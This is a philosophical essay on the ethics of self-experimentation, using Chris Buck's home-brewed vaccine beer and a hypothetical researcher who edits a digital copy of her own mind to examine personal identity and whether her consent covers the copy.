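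The FDA regulates vaccines, but RaDVaC gave people instructions for making one. When the biohacker Jo Zayner injected herself in 2017 with a home-made gene therapy meant to enlarge her muscles, the FDA warned the public about the dangers. A warning may discourage people from copying an experiment, but it does not stop anyone who has the materials. Four legal scholars addressed the problem in a Science paper, *Self-experimentation, ethics and regulation of vaccines*. In announcing the paper, the University of Illinois cautioned that something can still go wrong when well-respected scientists write the instructions.

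Chris Buck, a virologist at the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tested the boundary between work and home more directly. He studies polyomaviruses, which can destroy a transplanted kidney when drugs have weakened the patient's immune system. Buck engineered yeast to produce empty shells of one such virus. The shells cannot infect anyone but may help the immune system recognize the virus. Mice that ate the live yeast made antibodies. He then proposed to brew beer with the yeast, drink it and test his blood, but an NIH ethics committee told him he could not.

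Buck set up a small laboratory in his dining room, recreated the yeast at his own expense and founded a nonprofit corporation with himself as the only employee. In May 2025 he drank a pint of the beer a day for five days, and he repeated the course twice at seven-week intervals. He had no ill effects. His antibodies to two subtypes of the virus rose, but his antibodies to the subtype whose protein was in the beer did not reach the level thought to protect transplant patients.

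A second NIH committee objected when Buck wanted to post his results on a preprint server, a website for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. In December he and his brother posted them elsewhere, along with a recipe. On February 4, 2026, two days after Science News asked an NIH official about the ethics of the work, Buck learned by letter that he was on paid leave pending an investigation. The letter did not say what the investigation was about, but it did say that the leave was not an adverse action.

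According to Buck, the committee maintained that his kitchen experiment was related to his official duties and therefore counted as unauthorized research on a human subject, a form of misconduct for which he could lose his job. Smithsonian magazine's *This Scientist Brewed and Drank His Own Vaccine Beer*, however, treats it as settled that the committee has no authority over his work as a private citizen.

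Buck replies that the Common Rule's definition of a human subject describes a relationship between two people, and that an investigator can no more be his own subject than he can marry himself. He also argues that applying the rule to a self-experimenter would be absurd, because a self-experimenter cannot fail to obtain his own consent. This is a good argument against requiring a consent form, but it does not show that review as a whole would be absurd. A committee also judges whether a risk is worth taking, and an investigator can be wrong about that even when he fully consents.

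Buck also denies that he was doing research in the legal sense. The Belmont Report of 1979, on which the Common Rule is based, separates research from health care that is "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient." Buck classes the beer as self-care because he hoped the yeast would benefit his urinary tract and his general well-being. He is right that planning to publish does not turn care into research, since doctors often publish reports on patients they have treated in the ordinary way. But the word "solely" is a serious problem for him, because he told Science News that the vaccine was the most important work of his career and that he wanted to make it available to everyone. He also described the home experiments as consistent with his job of producing and spreading scientific knowledge. Halassy could argue far more easily that her self-experiment was care, because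 she had a tumor in her chest muscle.

Buck's brother and other relatives also drank the beer, and the brothers reported no ill effects. Nobody tested the relatives' blood, so they may not formally have been subjects, but the argument that a man cannot wrong himself does not apply to them. Buck's brother also founded a company to sell the yeast. The FDA has more authority over sales. Buck accepts that without its approval nobody may claim that the beer prevents a disease, and he hopes to sell the yeast as a food, which needs much less testing than a vaccine. Preston Estep, who founded RaDVaC, says that the brothers are selling "a vaccine factory" rather than a vaccine.

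The committee's position is hard to judge without its own account. An employer may reasonably refuse to lend its laboratory, name or staff to an experiment. It needs a much better reason to control what an employee eats at home, and his expertise on the food does not seem to be one. Restricting him from giving the food to other people would be easier to defend.

### Doing an experiment and publishing it

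Many of these disputes mix two questions that Jonathan Pugh, Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu separate in *Self-censorship*. The *performance question* is whether it is ethical to experiment on oneself, and the *publication question* is whether it is ethical to publish the findings as scientific research.

Pugh and his co-authors answer the performance question according to whether the activity is research, which they judge by its purpose, what the person does and the data she collects. Research usually follows a documented plan whose results should apply to other people, and it often collects more data than ordinary care would need. When a self-experiment is clearly research, they see no reason to exempt it from the usual oversight. Otherwise, they would leave it to the norms of medical care or, outside medicine, to the experimenter's own choice, as long as she uses no institutional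 resources and nobody assists her.

They argue that journal editors should judge a self-experiment that lacked prior approval by whether it was compatible with the values that ethics committees exist to protect, rather than reject it automatically. The experimenter must have understood what she was doing and chosen it freely, the risks to her must have been reasonable, and neither the experiment nor the report should seriously endanger others. They think Halassy's report meets these conditions. They also encourage self-experimenters who expect to publish to seek approval first, if the committee can act quickly enough.

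Even if a self-experiment fails on these points, there might still be a case for publishing it. Pugh and his co-authors imagine a self-experimenter who takes a terrible risk during a psychotic episode and happens to discover something important. She was in no condition to consent, and nobody should have let her do it. But refusing to publish afterward would not undo the risk and might deprive other people of the benefit. They set this argument against the strict view that journals should never publish research that violates ethical codes, and they do not try to choose between the two.

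The distinction explains why Halassy's board and the journals could reach different verdicts without contradicting each other. It also shows that, although Golding's psychiatrist could take over if Golding's life was in immediate danger, nobody was responsible for judging whether the experiment was acceptable until he submitted the finished paper to a journal. The distinction has two weaknesses. Because purpose helps decide what counts as research, a self-experimenter has an incentive to be vague about her purpose until the results are in. And editors can restrain only people who want to publish in a journal. RaDVaC and Buck both put their methods online without an editor's approval, and anyone could follow them.

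### Whether Mara's copy would be a second subject

A committee that excused lone self-experimenters from review would still have to decide whether Mara was one. Hanley and his co-authors would excuse her if there were no one else to protect, and Annas would excuse her if she experimented only on herself. Buck would excuse her because a self-experimenter necessarily has his own consent.

Buck's test is the easiest to apply because it does not depend on any theory of personal identity. When Golding ate his rice, nobody could refuse on his behalf while he went on eating. When Mara sits down at her keyboard on Thursday, the copy has been awake since Wednesday. It can tell her to stop, and she can ignore it. She can also withhold information from it, such as what happened to an earlier copy. Consent rules exist to prevent these abuses, and Mara could commit them even if she and the copy were in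 some sense the same person.

The researcher might answer that the copy remembers designing the study and is as much its investigator as she is. If the committee agreed, the study would have two investigators, one editing the other, and Annas thought that having more than one investigator-subject was reason enough for review. The experiment with ten copies from one backup would be even less like a lone researcher's self-experiment.

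A lawyer for Mara might instead argue that an emulation is not "a living individual" and so cannot be a human subject under the Common Rule. The drafters had no reason to consider software, and a court might accept this argument. If it did, Mara would need no leniency for self-experimenters, because the rule would protect neither her own copy nor a stranger's. But the legal argument would be a poor reason to edit a mind that can be frightened, and a committee that believed the copy could feel should treat it as a subject whether or not the law required it.

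Leniency could still cover only one part of the experiment, the scan. When Mara is scanned on Tuesday, she is the only person in the study and the only one who would be injured if the scan went wrong. A committee that trusts investigators with their own bodies could let her go ahead on her own signature. By Thursday there would be a second subject, so the committee should review the edit in full.

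## Whether the copy is the same person as the researcher

A committee that calls the copy a second subject assumes that it is somebody other than Mara. She might object that its mind is her own, since it has her memories, her character and her favorable view of the experiment. People who hope to build emulations do not consider the question settled. Randal Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists personal identity and the "copy problem" among the field's key issues.

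Mara's argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "same." Two new coins can be the same in the sense that nobody can tell them apart, which philosophers call qualitative identity. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing. The philosopher Eric Olson points out in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a replica of the Rosetta Stone could match the original down to its atoms and still be a different stone, because the original dates from the second century BC and the replica from today. Someone can also remain numerically the same while changing a great deal, as Mara at fifty is the same person as a five-year-old she hardly resembles. So the copy's resemblance to Mara, however close, doesn't establish whether it is the person who signed the consent form on Monday.

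### One Mara on Monday, two candidates on Wednesday

On Wednesday the woman in the laboratory and the copy both remember signing. Suppose that both are right:

1. The woman in the laboratory is numerically the same person as Monday's Mara.
2. The copy is numerically the same person as Monday's Mara.
3. If two things are each identical to a third, they are identical to each other.
4. So the woman and the copy are one person.
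5. But at noon the woman is eating lunch and the copy is not, and one person cannot both eat lunch and not eat it at the same moment.

Since 3 is a rule of logic, it seems that 1 or 2 must be false. Practical Ethics' *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* makes the same point using death as the example. If two minds were numerically identical, one could not die while the other went on living.

Philosophers usually discuss fission in a more symmetrical case. In *Personal Identity*, Derek Parfit (1971) discussed an operation David Wiggins had imagined, in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. Either he survives as neither of them, as one, or as both. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so he would presumably survive if only one half reached a new body. "How could a double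 success be a failure?" Parfit asked. Yet the two people start out exactly alike, so nothing could make the man one of them rather than the other. And if he were both, two different people would be the same person, which is a contradiction.

Only one candidate for being Mara has kept her whole brain and body, and most people would say without hesitation that this one is Mara. Philosophers disagree about why, and about whether the copy also has any claim to be her.

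### The same body

Bernard Williams thought that duplication shows a person cannot continue to exist without her body. In his argument, as Parfit reports it, a man alive today is psychologically continuous with Guy Fawkes, who died in 1606. If there were only one such man, we might want to say that he is Fawkes. If there were two, we would have equally good grounds for saying this of each, but we could not say it of both. Williams held that we should not affirm an important judgment in one case and deny it in another unless the grounds differ importantly, so we should not say that the single man is Fawkes either. By this reasoning, the copy is not Mara, and it would not have been Mara even if the scan had destroyed her brain.

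Olson reaches the same conclusion by asking what sort of thing a person is. He thinks the most natural answer is that we are animals, a view known as animalism. A scan may kill an animal or leave it unharmed, but it does not turn the animal into information and send it anywhere. He writes that you could not point to a computer and say that it was once an embryo of a few dozen cells. Mara was once such an embryo, so the copy is not Mara but somebody new, who began on Wednesday and has false memories of signing a form.

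Many people reject animalism because of brain transplants. If surgeons moved Mara's brain into another woman's empty skull, most of us would expect Mara to wake up in the new body, although much of the animal would stay behind. Someone persuaded by this can say, as a few philosophers do, that Mara is her brain rather than the whole animal. But this view doesn't make the copy Mara either, since her brain also stays where it was during the scan. Olson's underlying principle is that a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once, and no matter passes from Mara to the computer.

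To allow that the copy could be Mara, a critic has to deny that people need material continuity. One way is to compare her to a clay statue. A statue can get a new arm and then consist of different clay, and perhaps a person can likewise consist first of an organism and later of part of a computer. Olson replies that this merely asserts what was in doubt, that a person can survive a complete change of matter all at once. The reply is fair, but his own principle about material things is also an assertion, and someone who firmly believes she could travel by teleporter will not accept it.

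### The same psychology, provided there is only one

The most popular accounts of personal identity appeal to *psychological continuity*. A later person is psychologically continuous with an earlier one if her memories, intentions and traits resemble the earlier person's and causally depend on them, much as yours today depend on yours yesterday. The copy appears to meet this condition. It remembers the pen and the form because Mara held the pen, and the memory reached it through her brain, the scan and the software.

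The woman in the laboratory also qualifies, so anyone who equates identity with continuity faces the contradiction again. The usual remedy is to add a *no-branching clause*. In Parfit's version, two people at different times are the same person if they are psychologically continuous and neither is psychologically continuous with anyone else alive at the other's time.

The clause gives a strange result in Mara's case. On Tuesday night the scan is an inactive file, so she has no rival and goes home as Mara. On Wednesday a technician starts the copy. Mara and the copy are now rivals, so neither meets the condition. If meeting it is the only way to be Monday's Mara, then Monday's Mara no longer exists. Olson concludes that "nondestructive uploading would be fatal." Mara could cease to exist in the middle of a sentence, and the woman who finished it would notice nothing. Olson adds that, for all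 he knows, Martians are scanning his brain and starting a copy at this moment, in which case he is about to be replaced too. Parfit offered the clause only as a sufficient condition, so he is not committed to Mara's disappearance. He thought that when continuity branches, we should stop describing it in terms of identity.

The clause also makes Mara's survival depend on something that does not otherwise affect her. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare makes this objection about ordinary fission: "More you-ish stuff around can't take you from survival to non-survival."

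A defender can repair the clause by using the body as a tiebreaker. When one branch keeps the original brain, that branch is the original person and the other is somebody new. Mara is then the woman in the laboratory and not the copy, which is the verdict most people want. But if the scan had killed her, the copy would have been Mara, because it would have had no competitor. Olson calls the repair arbitrary because it makes the body irrelevant to survival in one case and decisive in the other. That seems a little harsh, since a tiebreaker isn't arbitrary just because it applies only when there is a tie. It is still odd that the copy's identity would depend on whether a woman in another room was alive, even though the copy itself would be the same either way.

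### Parfit on surviving without being the same person

Parfit responded by asking why we care about the answer. He compared a man who regards division as death to someone who thinks that taking a drug to double his remaining years would kill him. The only difference is that with division the extra years run at the same time. He wrote that to treat losing one's identity by multiplying like losing it by dying "is to confuse nought with two."

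So Parfit separated identity from what matters in survival. The divided man is not identical to either of the people who wake up, but his relation to each contains everything he had reason to want from ordinary survival. *What Matters in Survival*, a set of notes on Parfit's later work, explains that he still thought there was no fact about which description of fission is true, though the best description may be that neither person is the original. On this account, what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. People who think a scanner and a computer are the wrong kind of cause can agree with Parfit about divided brains and still deny that Mara survives in her copy.

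If the scanner is good enough, Monday's Mara survives as both the copy and the woman in the laboratory, although perhaps neither is the same person as Monday's Mara. Parfit suggested new words for such cases. The copy could say that it *q-remembers* signing the form, meaning that it seems to remember signing, that somebody did sign, and that its belief depends on that event in the way a memory would. This leaves open who signed. The copy and the woman in the laboratory could also both call Monday's Mara "my past self" without being the same self as each other.

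Some philosophers share Parfit's doubts about the importance of identity but think he was wrong about fission. In *What Matters in Survival*, Heidi Savage (2018) argues that what matters requires a single existence over time, even if it does not require identity. Ordinary expectations seem to support her view. In an online debate, *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a participant otherwise sympathetic to uploading admits that if he lay down for a harmless scan, he would expect to get up from the same couch, not wake inside a simulation. But he acknowledges that somebody with his memories would get up from the couch, and somebody else with his memories would be very surprised to find himself in the computer. The expectation of a single future may be reliable only because nobody has yet been copied.

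Parfit was asking what Monday's Mara has reason to care about, which is a different question from whether she may agree to the edit on the copy's behalf. But if he is right, she cannot treat the copy as disposable, because on Monday she should be about as worried about what will happen to the copy on Thursday as she would be if it were going to happen to her.

### Lewis and the two people who signed

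In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis tried to keep both Parfit's view about what matters and the common-sense view that identity matters. His solution gives the copy a better claim that Monday's signature is its own than any account discussed so far.

Lewis thought of a person as something stretched out in time and made up of *stages*. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, he describes a stage as a physical object that walks, talks and thinks like a person but lasts only briefly. As *Survival and Identity*, a set of online notes on the paper, explains, a person is a maximal collection of stages that are all mentally continuous and connected with one another. "Maximal" means that no further stage could join. Mara's stages before the scan belong to two such collections. One continues with the woman in the laboratory, and the other skips from Tuesday to Wednesday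 and continues in the computer. The woman's later stages are not continuous with the copy's, so no single collection includes both. There were therefore two people from the start, who shared the stages before the scan.

If so, both the copy and the woman signed the form. Lewis discussed a similar case from Justin Leiber's novel *Beyond Rejection*, in which people have their minds recorded from time to time. If someone dies in an accident, technicians play the latest recording into a fresh body. Lewis counted this as fission at the moment of recording, with the second person interrupted for a while and then given a new body. On this view, Mara split on Tuesday, in the scanner.

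One objection is that only one woman was sitting at the desk on Monday. Lewis answered that when we count people at a particular time, we should count two who share a stage as one, which gives one person at the desk on Monday and two on Wednesday. The rule works for counting, but Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, pointed out that before the split this supposed pair is just like any ordinary single person, and is a pair only because of what will happen later. He compared the idea to claiming that East and West Germany were already different nations before 1945. If a power cut had stopped the technician from starting the copy on Wednesday, only one person would have signed on Monday. If Mara starts ten copies from the backup, eleven people signed. Lewis can accept this because he thinks the number of people depends on whole lives, not on what could be observed on Monday, but it is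 a very odd result for a view meant to save common sense.

Parfit's main objection was that Lewis's account satisfies the wrong person's wish to survive. Suppose that the woman dies in an accident on Friday and the copy lives for decades. On Monday, both hoped to live. Lewis's account guarantees that the stage they shared on Monday is connected to much later stages, but those stages belong to the copy, so they do not give the woman the survival she hoped for.

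Lewis replied that on Monday neither of them could have had a wish of her own, because they shared the stage that did the thinking and any thought in it belonged to both. The closest they could come to the ordinary wish to survive was a plural wish, either weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Lewis thought the weak wish was the important one, and it comes true. This is ingenious, but few people who hope to survive an accident would be satisfied to learn only that someone in their group had survived.

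The reply has an awkward consequence for Mara. Suppose she thinks, as she signs, "I will go home unharmed, and the copy will take the risk." On Lewis's account, this thought is the copy's as much as it is that of the woman in the laboratory, and it is false of the copy. The copy therefore shares in the signature and in any misunderstanding behind it. How far such a signature could bind the copy is a question about consent.

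### One person in two places

Some philosophers accept premises 1 and 2 and say that Mara becomes both. Michael Cerullo defended this view, called *branching identity*, in 2015. On this view, a person continues wherever her psychological structure continues, even if that means two streams of consciousness. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* argues similarly against the common assumption that after a harmless scan the original stream continues only in the original body. As far as the copy can tell, it lay down in the scanner and woke up somewhere else, without feeling its stream begin on Wednesday.

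The difficulty is premise 3. If the copy and the woman are each strictly identical to Mara, they are identical to each other, so one cannot eat lunch without the other eating it too. A defender can reply that "same person" does not mean strict identity here, but then it is hard to see what the view adds to Parfit's, which already implies that Mara survives as both without being identical to either.

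The distinction between *types* and *tokens* makes the reply clearer. The word "letter" contains the letter *t* twice, as two tokens of one type. Mark Walker writes in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that uploading preserves the type of a person but not the token, and that there may be good reason to think preserving the type is worth losing the token. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* rejects Lewis's shared stages and also uses types and tokens to allow for branching, with legal and moral responsibility in mind. Mara could then say that she and the copy are the same person in the way that two copies of a novel are the same book.

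Olson considers a closely related view, that a person is a pattern that a brain and a computer can share. He objects that such a pattern never changes. When people rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square pattern itself stays the same. Mara changes all the time, for instance by falling asleep, so by this argument she is not a pattern. A defender could answer that Mara is one *instance* of the pattern. Olson does not object to that, but the copy is then a second instance, and editing it leaves Mara unchanged, just as scribbling in one copy of *Moby-Dick* leaves the others clean.

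In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Jonah Goldwater argues that a person can be uploaded only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case there could be as many instances of a person as there are copies of a book. He is arguing against David Chalmers, who has defended uploading in several works since 2010 without treating minds as abstract. If Goldwater is right, Chalmers cannot treat a mind as both a particular thing and something a network can transmit.

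The case for uploading is stronger when the process is gradual, as in Karnofsky's thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time. Olson concedes that this version largely avoids the puzzles about branching and duplication, but he doubts that gradual uploading could work if all-at-once uploading does not. Even if sound, the argument for gradual uploading would not show that Mara has moved into her copy, because her brain was working as usual on Wednesday and nobody had replaced any of it.

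### What philosophers think about uploading

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports how many philosophers hold these positions, based on a 2020 survey. Of the philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it, or 23 percent. The percentages below include everyone who accepted an answer or leaned toward it.

| Case | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading (a digital emulation replaces the brain) | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
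| Teletransporter (new matter) | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

On personal identity, 43.7 percent of respondents favored a psychological view and 19.1 percent a biological one. Another 14.9 percent thought identity was a further fact beyond both, which might in principle attach to either candidate or to neither. Psychological views are therefore much more popular than the belief that anyone could survive uploading. Some who answered "death" may have doubted that an emulation would be conscious, not that it would be the same person. Only 39.2 percent thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 26.8 percent rejected the idea.

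None of these figures measures opinion about Mara's case. In the uploading question, an emulation replaces the brain, so no original remains who could be the same person instead. If the original were still in the laboratory, some of the 27.5 percent would presumably change their answer, but nobody asked them about that situation.

### Before and after the edit

So far this section has considered the copy only as it is just after the scan. When it wakes, it is about as close psychologically to Tuesday's Mara as anyone is to herself the day before, and every argument for calling it Mara is strongest then. By Thursday evening, Mara may have changed it a great deal.

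Parfit distinguished two relations that an edit affects differently. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or two expressions of one lasting trait, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* needs only an overlapping chain of such links. An old man may remember nothing of his childhood and still be continuous with the child he was, because he remembers being forty and at forty he remembered being ten. Parfit thought connectedness was more important.

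An edit that only enlarges working memory would preserve most of the psychological connections between the copy and the researcher. The copy would still remember its training and its friends, and would still want to finish the study. A single larger edit could erase ten years of memories or remove its interest in science, which might break the psychological continuity between the two as well as weaken their connections. Adding new memories would not restore that continuity. If the researcher gave the copy a vivid memory of a holiday that nobody took, the copy would gain a false belief but no new connection to anyone.

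A series of small edits could change the copy just as much. Each version might be closely connected to the one before, even if the last had almost nothing in common with the first. Parfit imagined beings who reproduce by dividing and whose remote descendants are as distant from them psychologically as he was from his great-great-grandson. He would have called the last version of the copy a "descendant self" of Monday's Mara, not one of her future selves.

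Many people welcome treatments that alter their characters and desires, and Parfit remarked that only the very self-satisfied would regard such a change as a kind of death. So Mara can reasonably say that a copy with a better memory and a slightly different temperament is still closely related to her. She cannot say this of every edit she might want to try, and she may not know beforehand whether a particular edit will preserve that close relation. Her claim to be experimenting on herself weakens as the edit grows, and she is likely to need that claim most for large edits. She might answer that the mind she edits on Thursday morning is still very like her own, however it turns out. That is true, but the edited mind has to live with the result.

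The size of the edit matters less, or matters differently, on the other accounts. An animalist would say that the copy was never Mara, so no edit could stop it from being her, and that the woman in the laboratory would remain the same person even if a stroke wiped out her memory. On Lewis's account, a drastic edit might end one of the two people who signed the form, and the mind that woke up afterward would belong to someone else, who had not signed it.

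If a researcher named Mara saves a backup of herself on Tuesday, she will keep changing but the file will not. If she starts a new copy from it twenty years later, the copy may be more closely connected to who she was on Monday than she is herself.

### Two subjects, whichever of them is Mara

Mara needed the copy to be the same person as Monday's Mara, but the committee is concerned with whether the copy is the same person as the woman at the keyboard, and philosophers disagree far less about that. Williams and Olson think that one of the two is Mara and the other is new. Under a strict no-branching clause, both are new. Parfit thought that if two people came out of a division and could live at opposite ends of the earth, it would be "intolerable to deny that they were different people." He also specified that a chain of continuity must run in one direction of time. The copy and the woman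 each have such a chain back to Monday's Mara, but none connects them to each other. Lewis thought that there had been two people all along.

That leaves the views on which Mara and her copy remain one person. To describe what this could be like, Parfit imagined being able to disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a mathematics exam, he divides his mind, works on a different calculation with each hand, and then reunites his mind to write up the better one. While he is divided, neither half is aware of what the other is thinking, but afterward he remembers both calculations. Parfit was willing to say that only one person took the exam, because the division was brief and there was only one body. Mara and her copy, however, have separate bodies, and their minds will never be reunited unless somebody learns to merge their memories.

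Even in the exam, there were two streams of experience, and a pain in one could have gone unfelt in the other. The same is true of two tokens of one type and of two branches of one person. If an edit frightens the copy, the researcher who made it will not feel that fear.

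## Whether the researcher's consent covers the copy

Mara can frighten her copy without feeling the fear herself, but that alone does not make the edit wrong. Surgeons are allowed to hurt patients largely because the patients have agreed to it. So Mara could stop insisting that the copy is herself and rely on consent instead. She would then have to show that someone entitled to consent to the edit did so.

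Whether anyone consented to the edit depends on when it was proposed. Suppose a researcher, Mara, signs a form on Monday that describes the edit, and her copy wakes on Wednesday remembering that it signed. Now suppose instead that Monday's form covers only the scan, and Mara thinks of the edit on Wednesday, when the copy is already awake. She might decide on her own to go ahead, or she might ask the copy, and the copy might agree.

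The precedent argument is strongest when the copy agrees on Wednesday and weakest when Mara decides at lunch without asking it. Whether Monday's form is enough is contested, because the copy remembers consenting but nobody has asked it anything since it woke.

### Deciding without asking

When Mara decides at lunch, the copy remembers agreeing only to a scan. Even on Lewis's view, in which the copy also signed Monday's form, Mara's decision is not the copy's, because they stopped sharing stages on Tuesday. She is deciding what will happen to the mind of another adult, who is awake and able to answer.

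If being the same person as her copy let Mara consent for it, the copy could also consent for her. Suppose the copy decides that the edit would be more informative if a surgeon made the equivalent change in Mara's living brain. No surgeon would accept the copy's decision as Mara's consent, so her decision shouldn't count as the copy's consent either. Mara can edit the copy because she controls the computer, but that control doesn't give her permission to do so.

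Mara might also say that she knows the copy well enough to be sure it would agree. Sometimes that is enough. Parfit (2002) considered a lie that would save someone's life but would not work if the liar first asked her permission. He called this a "merely technical problem" and thought the lie was as innocent as one told to arrange a surprise party, since the person would consent if she could. But Mara can ask the copy by typing a question, and the edit will not save its life.

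### When the copy agrees

A copy that agrees to the edit is more like Golding, who starved himself of folate, than Mara is. It remembers designing the study, understands the edit, wants the result, and will suffer if the edit goes wrong. Someone who thinks Golding was entitled to his diet has good reason to think the copy is entitled to have its own mind edited. That permission belongs to the copy, and Mara is helping with its experiment, as the surgeon who cut Henry Head's nerve helped with his.

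The copy must also be free to refuse, and Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* shows how easily it might not be. A digital person with a deadline at work hires a company that makes temporary copies, and only half listens to the explanation. She goes to sleep and wakes alone in a pleasant hotel room. On a video call, the original tells her that she is the temporary copy and asks her to write the first half of a report. Afterward the copy will have dinner with her favorite people and go to sleep, and the original will carry on with her life. The copy protests, "I didn't want to BE the copy!" The original replies that they signed up for this and that people they care about are counting on them.

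The copy asks what will happen if she says no. The original answers that she will lose the dinner, spend the day in the hotel and still go to sleep at the end of it. The original offers her something better only when she still refuses. She can do the work and then retire to a community of copies that runs much more slowly, or she can stay at normal speed as something like the original's identical twin, on the condition that neither of them ever makes a temporary copy again.

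Karnofsky wrote the sketch to explain why anybody would accept such a role, and he imagines that some people would agree before hearing the better offers. For getting consent, the offers are in the wrong order. A copy that thinks it will end tonight whatever it says can choose only whether to work first. Mara should tell her copy at the start that it may decline, that it will go on running unedited if it does, and that it can stop the study later. The ban on further copies seems fair, because if a copy refuses, the person who made it probably did not think hard enough about what being the copy would involve.

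Even if a copy has a real way out, somebody could have engineered its answer. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively propose that digital minds capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. They add that consent will not reliably protect even minds as capable as a human adult, because somebody might design a mind to consent, or an unusually compliant person might copy herself until her copies formed an enormous exploited workforce. They also warn that experimenters could use exact copies to discover a particular mind's weaknesses.

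If the copy refuses, Mara needs no special skill to get a yes. She can restart the backup and ask more warmly, mention the grant, or hurry past the part about confusion until some version agrees. That agreement would mean little, even without threats, because Mara searched for the wording that produced it and the copy would know nothing of the earlier refusals. She should accept the first answer or, if she asks another copy, tell it what the others decided. If nine copies refuse and a tenth knows this and still agrees, its consent is worth taking seriously, although a committee should ask why it answered differently.

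### Whether a remembered signature is enough

If Mara relies on Monday's form, she can argue that the copy has already consented:

1. Consent counts because it expresses a person's own judgment that a risk is worth taking.
2. The copy wakes with the judgment Mara made on Monday, holds it for the same reasons and remembers making it.
3. A patient who signs on Monday does not have to sign again on Wednesday, and her mind is no closer to Monday's than the copy's is.
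4. So Monday's consent is the copy's consent too.

This is a good argument, partly because it does not require the copy to be Mara. It also explains why her signature would not cover a copy of a stranger, which would have the stranger's reasons instead of hers.

The main reply is that someone can agree to a plan partly because they expect to be spared. A man of seventy may vote for conscription both because he thinks the war is just and because he is too old to fight. If he woke up aged twenty, he would still think the war was just but might wish he had voted differently. Mara's judgment on Monday may likewise have rested partly on her expectation that she would go home unharmed. The copy inherits that judgment, then discovers that the expectation was false in its own case.

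How damaging this is depends on what Mara was thinking when she signed. If she assumed she would get up from the scanner and go home, the copy remembers agreeing that somebody else should take the risk. If she thought she was as likely to wake in the computer as in the laboratory, and signed anyway, she had considered the copy's position and accepted it. Karnofsky expects that most people would imagine the copy's side of the conversation before making a copy, and would like companies to help, perhaps by requiring consultations.

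An ethics committee could use a blunter test and ask Mara on Monday whether she would still sign if a coin toss decided whether the copy or her own brain was edited. If she refused, that would suggest her consent depends on being spared the edit, though she might reasonably refuse because her brain has no backup.

Step 2 also has a weakness that better planning cannot remove. Having someone's reasons for agreeing is not the same as agreeing. A colleague who wants the result as much as Mara does and finds the risk equally acceptable still has not volunteered. The copy's memories show that it will probably say yes, but someone still has to ask it on Wednesday.

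The comparison with a patient in step 3 also gives Mara only part of what she wants. A patient need not sign again on Wednesday, but she can change her mind that day, and her doctors must respect that. If Monday's signature counts as the copy's consent in the same way, the copy can also withdraw it. Calling the form a contract would not avoid the problem. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg asks whether, if one party to a contract were copied, it would apply to both the original and the copy, and he thinks contract law would have to change. But even a contract that bound them both would not entitle Mara to keep either of them in an experiment against her will.

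Mara could avoid a refusal by editing the scan before she starts it, so that the copy that woke on Wednesday would already have the edit. The case for relying on Monday's form is strongest here, because this resembles an ordinary operation, in which the patient signs, loses consciousness and wakes when it is over. However, a surgical patient consents to a scar that they will have to live with, whereas Mara will also go on living without the edit. She could still start an unedited copy first and ask it. If she doesn't because she is afraid of the answer, she has good reason to doubt that Monday's form covers the edit.

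### Dementia and the authority of an earlier self

In medicine, a patient can leave an advance directive, a set of instructions for a time when she can no longer make decisions about her care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox legal view is that whoever decides for her should follow the directive if there is one. If there isn't, they should try to work out what she would have chosen, and if they can't, they should choose what would be best for a patient in general.

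The hard cases involve dementia. A woman who values her intellect above everything might write that nobody should prolong her life if she becomes demented. Years later, she may no longer care about her intellect but enjoy gardening and music. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), Ronald Dworkin observed that we can consider her as she is now or in light of her whole life, and that the two views may recommend different things. He came to argue that her earlier decision should prevail even if it contradicts what she now wants. *Precedent Autonomy* (1999) discusses this principle, which gives the paper its title.

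Dworkin's defense relies on a distinction between two kinds of interest. *Experiential interests* are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying a game, and they end when the enjoyment does. *Critical interests* are interests in having the things one cares about turn out as one hopes. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought the woman's interest in avoiding what she saw as an undignified end likewise remains hers after she stops understanding it.

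Rebecca Dresser disagreed. She argued that a decision about care can affect only the present and the future, so it should serve the patient who is there now. She also raised the more radical possibility that, if psychological continuity is what makes someone the same person, a patient with severe dementia may not be the person who wrote the directive. According to *Descendants and Advance Directives* (Buford 2014), Allen Buchanan called this "the slavery argument" and David DeGrazia called it "the someone-else problem."

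In *Advance directives and the personal identity problem*, Buchanan offered a compromise. He argued that permanent unconsciousness and dementia can destroy some of what it takes to be a person, in which case there is no new person whose interests could conflict with the patient's earlier wishes. He and Dan Brock later argued that if the patient is still a person, letting a different person take over her affairs would violate her rights. If she is not, they argued, her earlier self has something like a property right over what remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a property right over a conscious being is controversial and needs more defense.

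Neither side helps Mara on Wednesday. Dworkin gave the earlier self authority because the later one could no longer govern her own life, but the copy can govern its own. On Buchanan and Brock's view, a copy that is a new person has a right to run its own affairs. In hospitals, an advance directive takes effect only when the patient cannot decide, and until then doctors ask her.

Directives are also most powerful when they refuse treatment. *Autonomy and the Demented Self* gives the example of a Jehovah's Witness, who may refuse a life-saving transfusion. But Pattinson notes that English courts recognize no right to receive a treatment because one has requested it, either at the time or in advance. Unlike most living wills, which protect a future patient from interference, Monday's form invites someone to interfere with a future mind that is perfectly well.

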